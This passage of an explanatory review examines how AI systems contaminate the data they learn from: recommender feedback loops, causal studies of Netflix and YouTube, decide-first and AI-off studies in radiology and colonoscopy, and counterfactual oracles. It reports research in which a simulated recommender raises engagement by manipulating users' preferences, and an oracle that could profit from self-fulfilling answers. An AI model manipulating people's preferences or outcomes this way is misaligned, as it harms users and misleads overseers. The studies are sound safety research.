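The combined method's errors were 8% to 13% lower than those of the doubly robust method. This is a modest gain, and three weeks is short compared with the years over which a recommender might change someone's taste in music. The method also assumes that people respond the same way in the new test as they did in the old logs. It is designed to predict how much people will stream under a new policy, so an accurate prediction includes any extra listening that comes from habits the policy creates.

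*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption that responses stay the same. Its method looks for patterns that repeat over time. To predict responses on a Saturday next month, for example, it can give extra weight to past Saturdays and use a model to adjust for other changes. Narrower time categories reduce the bias but leave fewer usable records. Using only Saturdays discards about six-sevenths of the log.

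They tested the method on two months of data from the video app Kuaishou. They used the first month to train policies for choosing among 100 videos and the second to evaluate them. The outcome was viewing time divided by the video's length, which can exceed 1 if people replay a video. The new method scored 1.67, compared with 1.02 for ordinary reweighting and 1.15 for a doubly robust method. But a simple prediction model without reweighting scored 1.48, and results varied widely between runs. The scores were averages of three offline estimates, so the test doesn't show how real viewers would have responded to the new policies.

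In simulations, the method did about as well as the older ones when repeating patterns had little influence. This matters for contamination because the changes a recommender causes may not repeat. Someone's behavior on past Saturdays can help predict what they will do next Saturday, but if a year of recommendations has gradually given them a taste for baking videos, their log has no earlier example of that change.

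## Estimating the preferences people would have had without the system

Reweighting can't show what people would have liked if a recommender had never changed their tastes, and most platforms have no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate these preferences with models that rely on assumptions about how people choose, how tastes change and what "without the system" means.

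### Simulated users with known tastes

In a simulation, researchers set people's tastes themselves, so they can see how far the log departs from them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item. Users knew most of an item's value to them in advance, but they favored items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplied this known value by $n^{-0.8}$ for an item in position $n$, so the tenth item needed about six times the known value of the first to be chosen over it.

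The researchers trained each recommender on two schedules. On the first, they logged 50 steps without recommendations, trained the recommender once and observed 50 more steps. On the second, they logged 10 steps and then retrained the recommender at each of the next 90, using all the data so far. They measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, which ranked items by each user's true tastes.

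When the system was trained once, the similarity of users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, popularity ranking and all the personalized methods made users' choices more alike than their tastes warranted, without giving users more value. Users who got the least value generally became the most like their nearest neighbor. A company with only these logs might conclude that its users' tastes were converging, even though they had not changed.

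In a preliminary simulation, reweighting the logs reduced the excess similarity and increased the value users got. The simulation was a favorable case for reweighting because it assumed no lasting changes in users' tastes. Researchers can vary such assumptions with *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that includes this study among its examples.

### Subtracting the loop from a table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover true preferences from real data. Their method needs only a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. It uses no dates and no record of what the system recommended. They treat the observed table as a sum:

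$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{recom}}$$

Many pairs of tables add up to the same total, so they need further assumptions:

- The recommender works from similarities between items, which it calculates from the ratings.
- A single number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly its recommendations feed back into the ratings.
- The feedback leaves each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings roughly unchanged.
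- Each pass through the loop adds less than the one before, so the recommender never comes to dominate the data.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the table into shared patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like action films. Each pattern has a strength $\sigma$, which the loop increases:

$$\sigma_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}$$

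Solving this equation for $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ removes the assumed effect of the loop. With $\alpha = 1$, an observed strength of 0.5 falls to 0.41, but an observed strength of 2 falls to 0.78. The correction shrinks strong patterns more because the loop amplifies them more.

On synthetic data with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method was good at identifying the ratings that came from recommendations. Sinha and colleagues then applied it to real datasets to estimate the share of ratings that a recommender had affected.

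| Dataset | Known feedback | Share of ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two datasets | None | 4–5% |
| Music Lab, described as having no download counts | None | 11% |
| Music Lab, with download counts | Popularity counts | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, three datasets | Recommender | 28–38% |

The datasets with recommenders have the highest scores, which is encouraging. But the method also flags ratings in datasets where no recommender was running. It flags 15–22% of ratings on beer and wine sites, compared with 12% in a collection of food reviews. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that reviewers may be responding to the same features, such as a wine's age. If they are right, the method has counted shared taste as feedback. A single table gives little basis for telling the two apart, because either shared tastes or a system's influence can produce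 a strong pattern.

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 for every real dataset because this gave the clearest contrast, and did not measure the strength of the feedback. They also call the table of true ratings a "convenient fiction", and even in their model it includes the influence of advertisements and friends.

### A model in which preferences change

Neither of these approaches models how a recommender changes a person's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's preferences at time $t$ and each item as lists of numbers, $u_t$ and $x$. The item's value to the person is $x^{\top}u_t$, which is high when the two lists match. At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the person chooses one. Their preferences may then change. The operator's log contains the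 slates and choices but not the preferences.

To infer preferences from choices, the researchers have to assume a rule that connects them. In their experiments, the probability of choosing item $x$ from slate $s$ is

$$P(x \mid s,u_t) \propto P(s=x)\,e^{\beta x^{\top}u_t}$$

where $P(s=x)$ is how common the item is in the slate and $\beta$ is how consistently people choose what they value most. If two equally common items have values of 1 and 0, a person picks the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 4. Without an assumed rule, the same choices could reflect strong preferences and careless choosing or weak preferences and careful choosing.

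The method then estimates how preferences would develop under a different recommender:

1. A neural network learns from logged slates and choices. At each step it estimates the person's current preferences, and the choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of their next choice.
2. The new recommender produces a slate, and the model draws a simulated choice from it.
3. The model adds this choice to the person's history and updates the estimate of their preferences.
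4. The researchers repeat the simulation many times and average the results.

A simulation that starts from the present predicts how people's preferences would change from now on, but the old recommender may already have changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a second network uses a person's later choices to infer their initial preferences. The simulation can then start from those preferences with a different recommender. This comes closest to estimating what someone would have wanted without the system, although it can go back only to the beginning of the log.

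### Natural preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues also need to define how a person's preferences would have changed without the recommender's steering. Ideally, they would measure this natural preference shift in someone who knew the whole catalogue and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they approximate the shift with random recommendations, which still influence people but don't push them toward a goal.

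The researchers use natural preferences to judge what a recommender does. If someone comes to value a baking video at 0.9 after months of recommendations, but would have valued it at 0.2 after months of random ones, the difference of 0.7 counts as a departure. As a second, cruder standard, they use the person's initial preferences. They then train a recommender to maximize a combined score:

$$E\left[\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

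Each of the three terms measures the value of the chosen items according to a different set of preferences: those the recommender produced, the initial preferences, and the natural preferences. The experiments weight the terms equally. This penalizes items that people like only after the recommender has changed their preferences.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle and started near 130°. These users tended to drift toward preferences that were easier to satisfy, based on an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also made users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle, which gave a recommender that maximized engagement an incentive to push users there. The user model's dataset had 10,000 ten-step trajectories, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking its predictions.

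In the first test, the researchers gave the recommenders access to the simulated users' true behavior, a setup they call oracle training. A myopic recommender maximized its score at the next step, while a long-term one used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to maximize its score over the whole sequence. The table gives average totals over 1,000 trajectories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
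|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by changing people's preferences so that they liked what it showed. If their preferences had changed naturally, the same items would have had a negative total value to them. The penalty raised this value from −1.09 to 4.57 and cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The myopic recommender's engagement rose with the penalty, so the two goals did not always conflict.

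A real operator would not know users' true behavior and would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender on that model, the penalty still worked, raising the true value under natural preferences from −1.83 to 4.43. But the model greatly underestimated the problem, estimating a value of 2.05 under natural preferences for the unpenalized recommender from the first test, when the true value was −1.09. For the penalized one, it estimated 3.88, when the true value was 4.57. An operator using these estimates would have chosen the right recommender, but would have seen only about a third of the improvement and would not have known that the unpenalized one was doing harm.

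All these results come from simulated users, in a setting that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. They expect real people's preferences to change in more complex ways, and they note that an operator would have to design a choice rule. Their estimates remained fairly accurate when they deliberately used a somewhat inaccurate rule. A wrong rule also predicted choices less well, which could help an operator find a better one.

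Later tests of the method on real people are hard to find. Such testing is difficult partly because nobody can directly observe a person's preferences to check an estimate. A platform could still test the method's predictions about behavior by giving randomly chosen new users only random recommendations for several months, then comparing their choices with the predictions.

Experiments with real participants have examined a related question, whether recommendations change attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, people chose up to five YouTube videos in one session. One group's recommendations mostly matched the political slant of the video they had just watched, while another group's were evenly balanced. The limited effects on polarization are some evidence against large, rapid shifts like those in the simulation, but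 a single session can't show what years of recommendations do.

### Separating taste from recommendation at Netflix

Zielnicki and colleagues ask more narrowly how much of what real viewers watch depends on the current recommendations. Counting clicks on recommended items would overestimate this. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended winter hat. The count attributes the click to the recommendation, even though the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway.

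The Netflix model, in its version of June 2026, treats a recommendation as an addition to a title's appeal. The value of title $j$ to subscriber $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}B_j^{\top} + \sum_r \beta_{jr}\,\mathbf{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is the match between the subscriber's tastes and the title. The second is a bonus that depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage, such as in the large banner or among the top 25 recommendations. The third is chance. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US subscribers.

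The bonus is hard to separate from taste because the recommender shows titles to people who are likely to want them. The researchers compare subscribers about whom the recommender had the same information but who saw different titles. They attribute these differences in titles to the system's random exploration. The estimated bonus would be biased if something else caused the differences, such as information that the recommender used but the model didn't include.

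To check the model, they ran a five-week randomized experiment with eight groups of about 1 million subscribers. In each group they made some kinds of titles more prominent and others less so, and measured how viewing changed. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes, which is good evidence that the model captures which titles people substitute for one another. It doesn't show that the fitted tastes match what people would have liked without Netflix's recommender.

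The researchers kept these fitted tastes and changed the recommendations in the model. They estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. They think both losses are probably underestimates, because the bonus reflects people's trust in the current system, and people would probably trust a worse system less.

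They also examine why people who see a recommended title are so much more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who does not. They divide this gap into three parts:

- Selection, at 51.3%, is the part that would exist without the recommendation, because the system chose people who were already more likely to watch.
- Targeting, at 41.9%, is the additional effect of the recommendation on those people compared with its effect on an average subscriber.
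- Exposure, at 6.8%, is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average subscriber.

Exposure is a small share of the gap, but it triples an average subscriber's chance of watching. If that chance starts at 0.1%, exposure adds 0.2 percentage points, targeting about 1.2 and selection about 1.5. The people who see the recommendation then have about a 3% chance of watching, compared with 1.6% if the service had not recommended the title to them. Estimating their demand from a log of recommended viewing would therefore overstate it by almost a factor of two.

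The large targeting effect depends partly on the form of the model. The bonus for a given title and position is the same for every subscriber, but it raises the chance of watching more for people who are already fairly likely to watch. For example, a bonus that triples the odds raises a 0.1% chance to 0.3% and a 10% chance to 25%. The model can't represent two people with identical tastes who differ in how easily a recommendation persuades them.

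Five of the six authors were Netflix employees who held a stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. They don't claim to measure how much the recommendations benefit viewers.

The taste term is the main problem for finding uncontaminated preferences. The model calculates a subscriber's tastes from what they have watched, and the recommender influenced those choices. If Netflix promoted baking shows to someone for a year and they watched them, the model treats baking as part of their taste. Removing the bonus estimates what this person would watch tonight without a recommendation for a particular show, but not what they would watch if the year of promotion had never happened.

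### Bots that copy real YouTube users

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to see where the recommender would lead. They started with browsing histories recorded between October 2021 and December 2022 from a panel of 87,988 Americans. From these they selected 125 YouTube histories, 93 with heavy far-right viewing and 32 that were centrist.

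For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed the recommendations. One always took the first video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the last a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

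The experiment shows that blindly following YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 would have led to more moderate viewing. The conclusion about people's own preferences is harder to justify. The researchers define preference as the partisanship of the real person's viewing minus that of the bot following recommendations:

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

But the real person was using YouTube with its recommender running, so their viewing already includes its influence. Suppose a person's real viewing scores 0.20 and their bot's scores 0.12. The calculation gives a preference of 0.08 whether the person would have scored 0.20 without any recommendations, or would have scored 0.05 but moved right after years of them. Comparing them with a bot can't detect this lasting change in taste, because the bot has no tastes for the videos to alter.

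The researchers list further limits. YouTube made major changes to its algorithm in 2019, so the results don't apply to earlier years. The histories cover only desktop viewing, the researchers scored whole channels and not individual videos, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

In a second experiment, bots with far-right viewing histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. The experiment measures how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust to a change in viewing. A person's tastes and habits could take longer to change.

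A system can also make it harder for people to change what they like. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) studied Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that estimates how hard it is for a user to change preferences. The barrier rose over time among the users he analyzed, all of whom had changed preferences by this measure. The study is observational, so other changes over those years could have contributed.

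### Whether any baseline is neutral

One objection to all of these estimates is that their baselines also influence people's preferences. Random recommendations expose people to whatever is in the catalogue. If a service doubles its number of baking shows, random recommendations will include about twice as many of them, and people's "natural" taste for baking may grow as a result.

Initial preferences aren't neutral either, because they reflect everything that happened before the log began, including the influence of other platforms. Using them as the standard also means treating all later change as suspect, even when someone gradually learns to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

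*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents the difficulty more generally. Standard models of AI decisions represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function. The paper replaces it with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the person's current preferences and the AI's actions can change $\theta$. The designer then has to decide which preferences to use when judging the outcome. For example, a listener who dislikes jazz might come to love it after a month of hearing it. The month would be a waste by their original preferences but a success by their later ones. Always using the later preferences, however, would also mean approving of manipulation that leaves people satisfied. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

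A baseline can be useful without being neutral. Carroll and colleagues treat initial and natural preferences as reference points that they somewhat trust, and regard a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. In their simulation, the unpenalized long-term recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences it had produced but below zero by both reference points, so the warning did not depend on which one they chose. Measuring engagement alone also involves a value judgment, because it applies no penalty for changing what people want. If operators disclose their baseline, others can repeat the comparison with a different one.

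An approximate baseline is more useful for detecting manipulation than for producing training data. It can reveal that a recommender is changing people's preferences a lot, but a company that trains its next model on estimated natural preferences will also train it on any errors in the baseline.

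## Studies of people deciding without AI help

Instead of modeling what people would have chosen, an operator can have them choose with the AI's output out of sight. Most research on this concerns expert work such as medical diagnosis, in which an AI system suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. There are three main procedures:

- In a decide-first procedure, the person records an answer, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer.
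- In random withholding, the operator picks a small share of cases by chance and never shows the person the AI's output on them.
- In an AI-free period, the operator turns the system off for days or months.

| Procedure | Cleanest record it produces | Influence left in that record |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The answer given before the AI's output appears | Effects of AI output on earlier cases, and less effort because help is coming |
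| Random withholding | The decision on each withheld case | Effects of AI output on all the other cases |
| AI-free period | Decisions made late in the period | Changes that have not faded by then |

All three designs keep the AI's output on a case from affecting the person's answer to that case, which removes most immediate influence. They prevent selective exposure only if something other than the AI chose the cases and the options, as when a vet orders an X-ray. None prevents spillover from colleagues who use the system. Only a long AI-free period gives lasting changes time to fade.

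### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the decide-first procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

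Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings when radiologists saw its output immediately and on 89% when they decided first. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and the AI flagged only 11% of them. Among flagged findings, radiologists marked 71% as present when they saw the output immediately and 65% when they decided first. The effect is clearest near the threshold for flagging, where the AI was almost equally confident about flagged and unflagged findings.

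| AI confidence | Marked present, output shown immediately | Marked present, decided first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The share rises by 28 percentage points across the threshold for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately, and by 15 points for those who gave a provisional answer first. The 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings, because these radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

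Accuracy was almost the same whether participants saw the AI's output immediately (91%) or decided first (90%). The AI alone reached 94%. For findings on which radiologists normally agree, seeing the output immediately raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. These figures are approximate because the correct answer was a majority vote of earlier radiologists, and the researchers chose X-rays that had divided them.

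Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately also agreed more with one another than those who decided first. Their agreement scores were 0.55 and 0.49 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that judged its data by rater agreement would therefore prefer the data more influenced by the AI.

Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists. Median times in the two groups were 139 and 152 seconds per image, and the averages were 189 and 191 seconds, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate delay. But the radiologists seemed to like the procedure less. Those who decided first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. They also rated the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

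*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a similar procedure on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice.

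| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions without reducing their overall accuracy. The study does not report separate results for deciding first, but the three designs did not differ significantly. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though both of these differences could be due to chance.

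The gap between 49% and 27% shows why it matters which answer an operator keeps. Both figures are for final answers, which still contain much of the AI's influence even with forcing. An operator using a decide-first procedure should store the provisional answer separately and learn from that.

Evidence on how much the order matters is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one earlier experiment with laypeople in which deciding first slightly improved predictions, and another that detected no anchoring in either order. The AI output in these studies was also brief, such as a flag, a score or a suggested ingredient. A language model can produce long arguments for its answer and replies to objections, which might lead people to revise their provisional answers far more often than the radiologists did. They would still give those provisional answers before seeing any AI output.

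AI can still influence a provisional answer, however. By the twentieth X-ray, a radiologist has seen the AI's output on 19 others and may have started to look for what it tends to flag. People may also try less hard when they know help is coming. The colonoscopy study discussed next cites an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

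In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied whether doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI changes after they get used to working with it.

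In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a larger trial, the system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were still learning to use the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

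| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the system and became less attentive without it.

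The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 in a period of similar length afterward. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centers with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually high figure returns to normal.

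Detection on AI-on days was 3.1 points lower than before, which is another reason for caution, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the only change had been that doctors became worse without the system, detection with it should not have fallen. Doctors might have become less attentive on AI-on days too, but a change in patients or workload would also explain a fall on both kinds of day.

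Outside experts raised similar doubts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Another expert quoted by the centre pointed to major changes in the endoscopy department midway through the study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, patient mix and the season as possible explanations.

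Letters in the journal focused more on what hospitals should do. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool takes over one part, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. This was more cautious than their comment, reported by The Hospitalist, that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior."

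A Norwegian trial has since found no clear decline in how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
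|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they used AI. For experienced doctors, a fall of about five percentage points between the first and last phases is within the margin of error. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors' skills can change over several months for other reasons.

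The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once the AI is gone. If so, withholding AI from scattered cases is a poor way to collect decisions free of its influence, because people return to the AI after each one. A continuous AI-free period would give a better record, though neither study shows how long it should last. In Norway, experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place an average of about four months after those with AI.

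The Polish data also show how unassisted decisions can mislead an operator who treats them as a clean baseline. Comparing AI-on days with AI-off days suggests that the system raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, even though detection with AI was lower than it had been before the system was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy have overstated its benefit in this way. Training data could be skewed too. If unassisted detection really fell, the records of 1,000 examinations from AI-off days would list about 60 more patients as free of adenomas than the records of 1,000 similar examinations from before the AI.

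### Learning only from withheld cases

Two proposals from AI safety research would train a system only on withheld cases, to prevent it from learning from responses it has influenced.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a method he calls counterfactual oversight. Developers usually collect labeled data, train a system on it and then deploy it, but the cases the system handles after deployment may differ from those it trained on. Christiano proposes drawing training cases at random from the ones the deployed system handles, having people judge them, and continuing to train the system.

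Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* discusses a system that buys assets. A simple rule such as "buy whatever will be worth more tomorrow" could fail if the asset is frozen or the purchase is unethical. Suppose the system considers 50 purchases and one is chosen at random for human review. A person who has not seen the system's prediction decides whether to approve the purchase, and the answer becomes training data. For the other 49, the system predicts what that person would have decided and acts on the prediction. Because people review so few cases, they can spend much longer on each.

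According to *human in the counterfactual loop*, if the predictor is strong, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that human oversight would also have made. Contamination would cause the second kind of failure. If years of watching the system have made reviewers more tolerant of risky purchases, the system will learn their new standard and predict it correctly. If the system also proposes the purchases, reviewers judge only options it has selected.

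Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could have an incentive to give answers that make themselves come true. Their counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by giving rewards only for answers that nobody reads. One round works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
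2. The oracle produces its answer, and with a small probability the operator's system erases it before anyone can read it.
3. If the system erases the answer, it waits for the actual profit and scores the oracle's accuracy automatically.
4. If it does not erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

With $F$ for the actual profit, $o$ for the oracle's answer and $I_E$ equal to 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

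$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2$$

The answer that maximizes the expected reward is $o = E[F \mid E]$, the expected profit given that nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this in a simulation with 26 companies. When people read a prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle learned only from erased rounds, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. Its published predictions still didn't match actual profits, as intended, because they estimated what the companies would have earned if nobody had read them.

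If engineers had instead retrained an ordinary predictor on the published rounds, its prediction for this company would have risen from 6 to 7.8 and eventually settled at 10.5. That final prediction would be accurate, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but 75% higher than the profit the company would have made without the prediction.

The design assumes that earlier answers don't affect later rounds. In the simulation, a company's profit in an erased round is always the same, however many predictions investors have read before. Real investors might have moved their money because of last year's predictions, and $E[F \mid E]$ would then include the effect of those predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke do rule out a narrower kind of influence by forbidding anyone to put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because that oracle's answer could affect the outcome used to score the first oracle.

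Later papers describe the same idea differently. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the system gains nothing by influencing the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. Users would then never lose an answer, but the erasures would no longer produce real unassisted decisions to learn from.

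### How earlier AI use affects withheld cases

Suppose people use an AI system for 50,000 decisions between options A and B, and the operator withholds its output on a random 2%. This gives 1,000 unassisted decisions. If people had never used the AI, 40% would choose A. With its output in view, 60% do. Suppose also that 30% of this effect carries over to cases in which people do not see the output. The share choosing A in the withheld cases is then

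$$40\% + 0.3 \times (60\% - 40\%) = 46\%$$

Training on the withheld cases is still much better than training on all 50,000 decisions, 59.7% of which are for A, because it reduces the error from almost 20 percentage points to 6. But the operator would underestimate the AI's influence, as with spillover into a holdout group, measuring it as 14 points instead of 20.

A larger sample would not correct this. With 1,000 independent decisions, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 49%, which already excludes the true 40%.

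If the operator knew the carryover $c$, it could calculate the original share $p$ from the withheld share $w$ and the assisted share $a$:

$$p = \frac{w - ca}{1-c}$$

With the correct carryover of 0.3, the estimate is 40%. A carryover of 0.1 would give 44%, and 0.5 would give 32%. The withheld cases alone cannot show which value is right. An operator could learn more by randomly assigning some people to several months without the AI. If their share choosing A gradually fell from 46% toward 40% while other users' share on withheld cases stayed the same, that would be evidence of carryover. This test would miss any change that outlasted those months, as happened when people left X's ranked feed but kept following the same accounts.

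The formula also assumes that carryover moves unassisted decisions toward assisted ones. In the Polish colonoscopy data, the unassisted detection rate after AI was introduced was lower than both the rate before AI and the AI-assisted rate. Losing a skill can therefore distort a record in a different direction from adopting the AI's opinions, and no value of $c$ between 0 and 1 would correct this distortion.

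### Judgments with a right answer and choices that express wants

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. For example, a laboratory can confirm an adenoma, and a nutrition table shows which ingredient has the most carbohydrates. Researchers can therefore separate good advice from bad and see whether people follow both. They can also detect whether people's unassisted decisions get worse, if the cases are comparable.

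A person's choice of film or sofa can't be checked against a correct answer. Suppose someone first picks a gray sofa, then switches to a green one after an AI system recommends it. The system may have pointed out something she cares about, such as a washable cover, or it may have talked her into a sofa she will regret. Her initial choice is free of that recommendation's influence but might be less informed, as in the MovieLens experiment, where people avoided films they were unsure about.

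Random withholding can still measure influence on such choices. If 60% of people choose A with the AI's output and 46% choose it without, the output changes what people choose, whichever option is better for them. But the operator can't use accuracy to decide which figure is closer to what people want, or to notice that the figure without the output has drifted from 40% to 46%. A radiology department could check its unassisted readings against biopsies. For sofas, the nearest equivalent is to ask people months later whether they are happy with their choice, and by then living with the sofa may have changed their taste.

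## Human comparisons used to train language models

To learn what people want, chatbot developers often pay annotators to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Because developers commission these comparisons for training, they can choose who makes them and under what conditions. It is harder to make sure that annotators haven't asked another chatbot for help.

### From comparisons to a reward model

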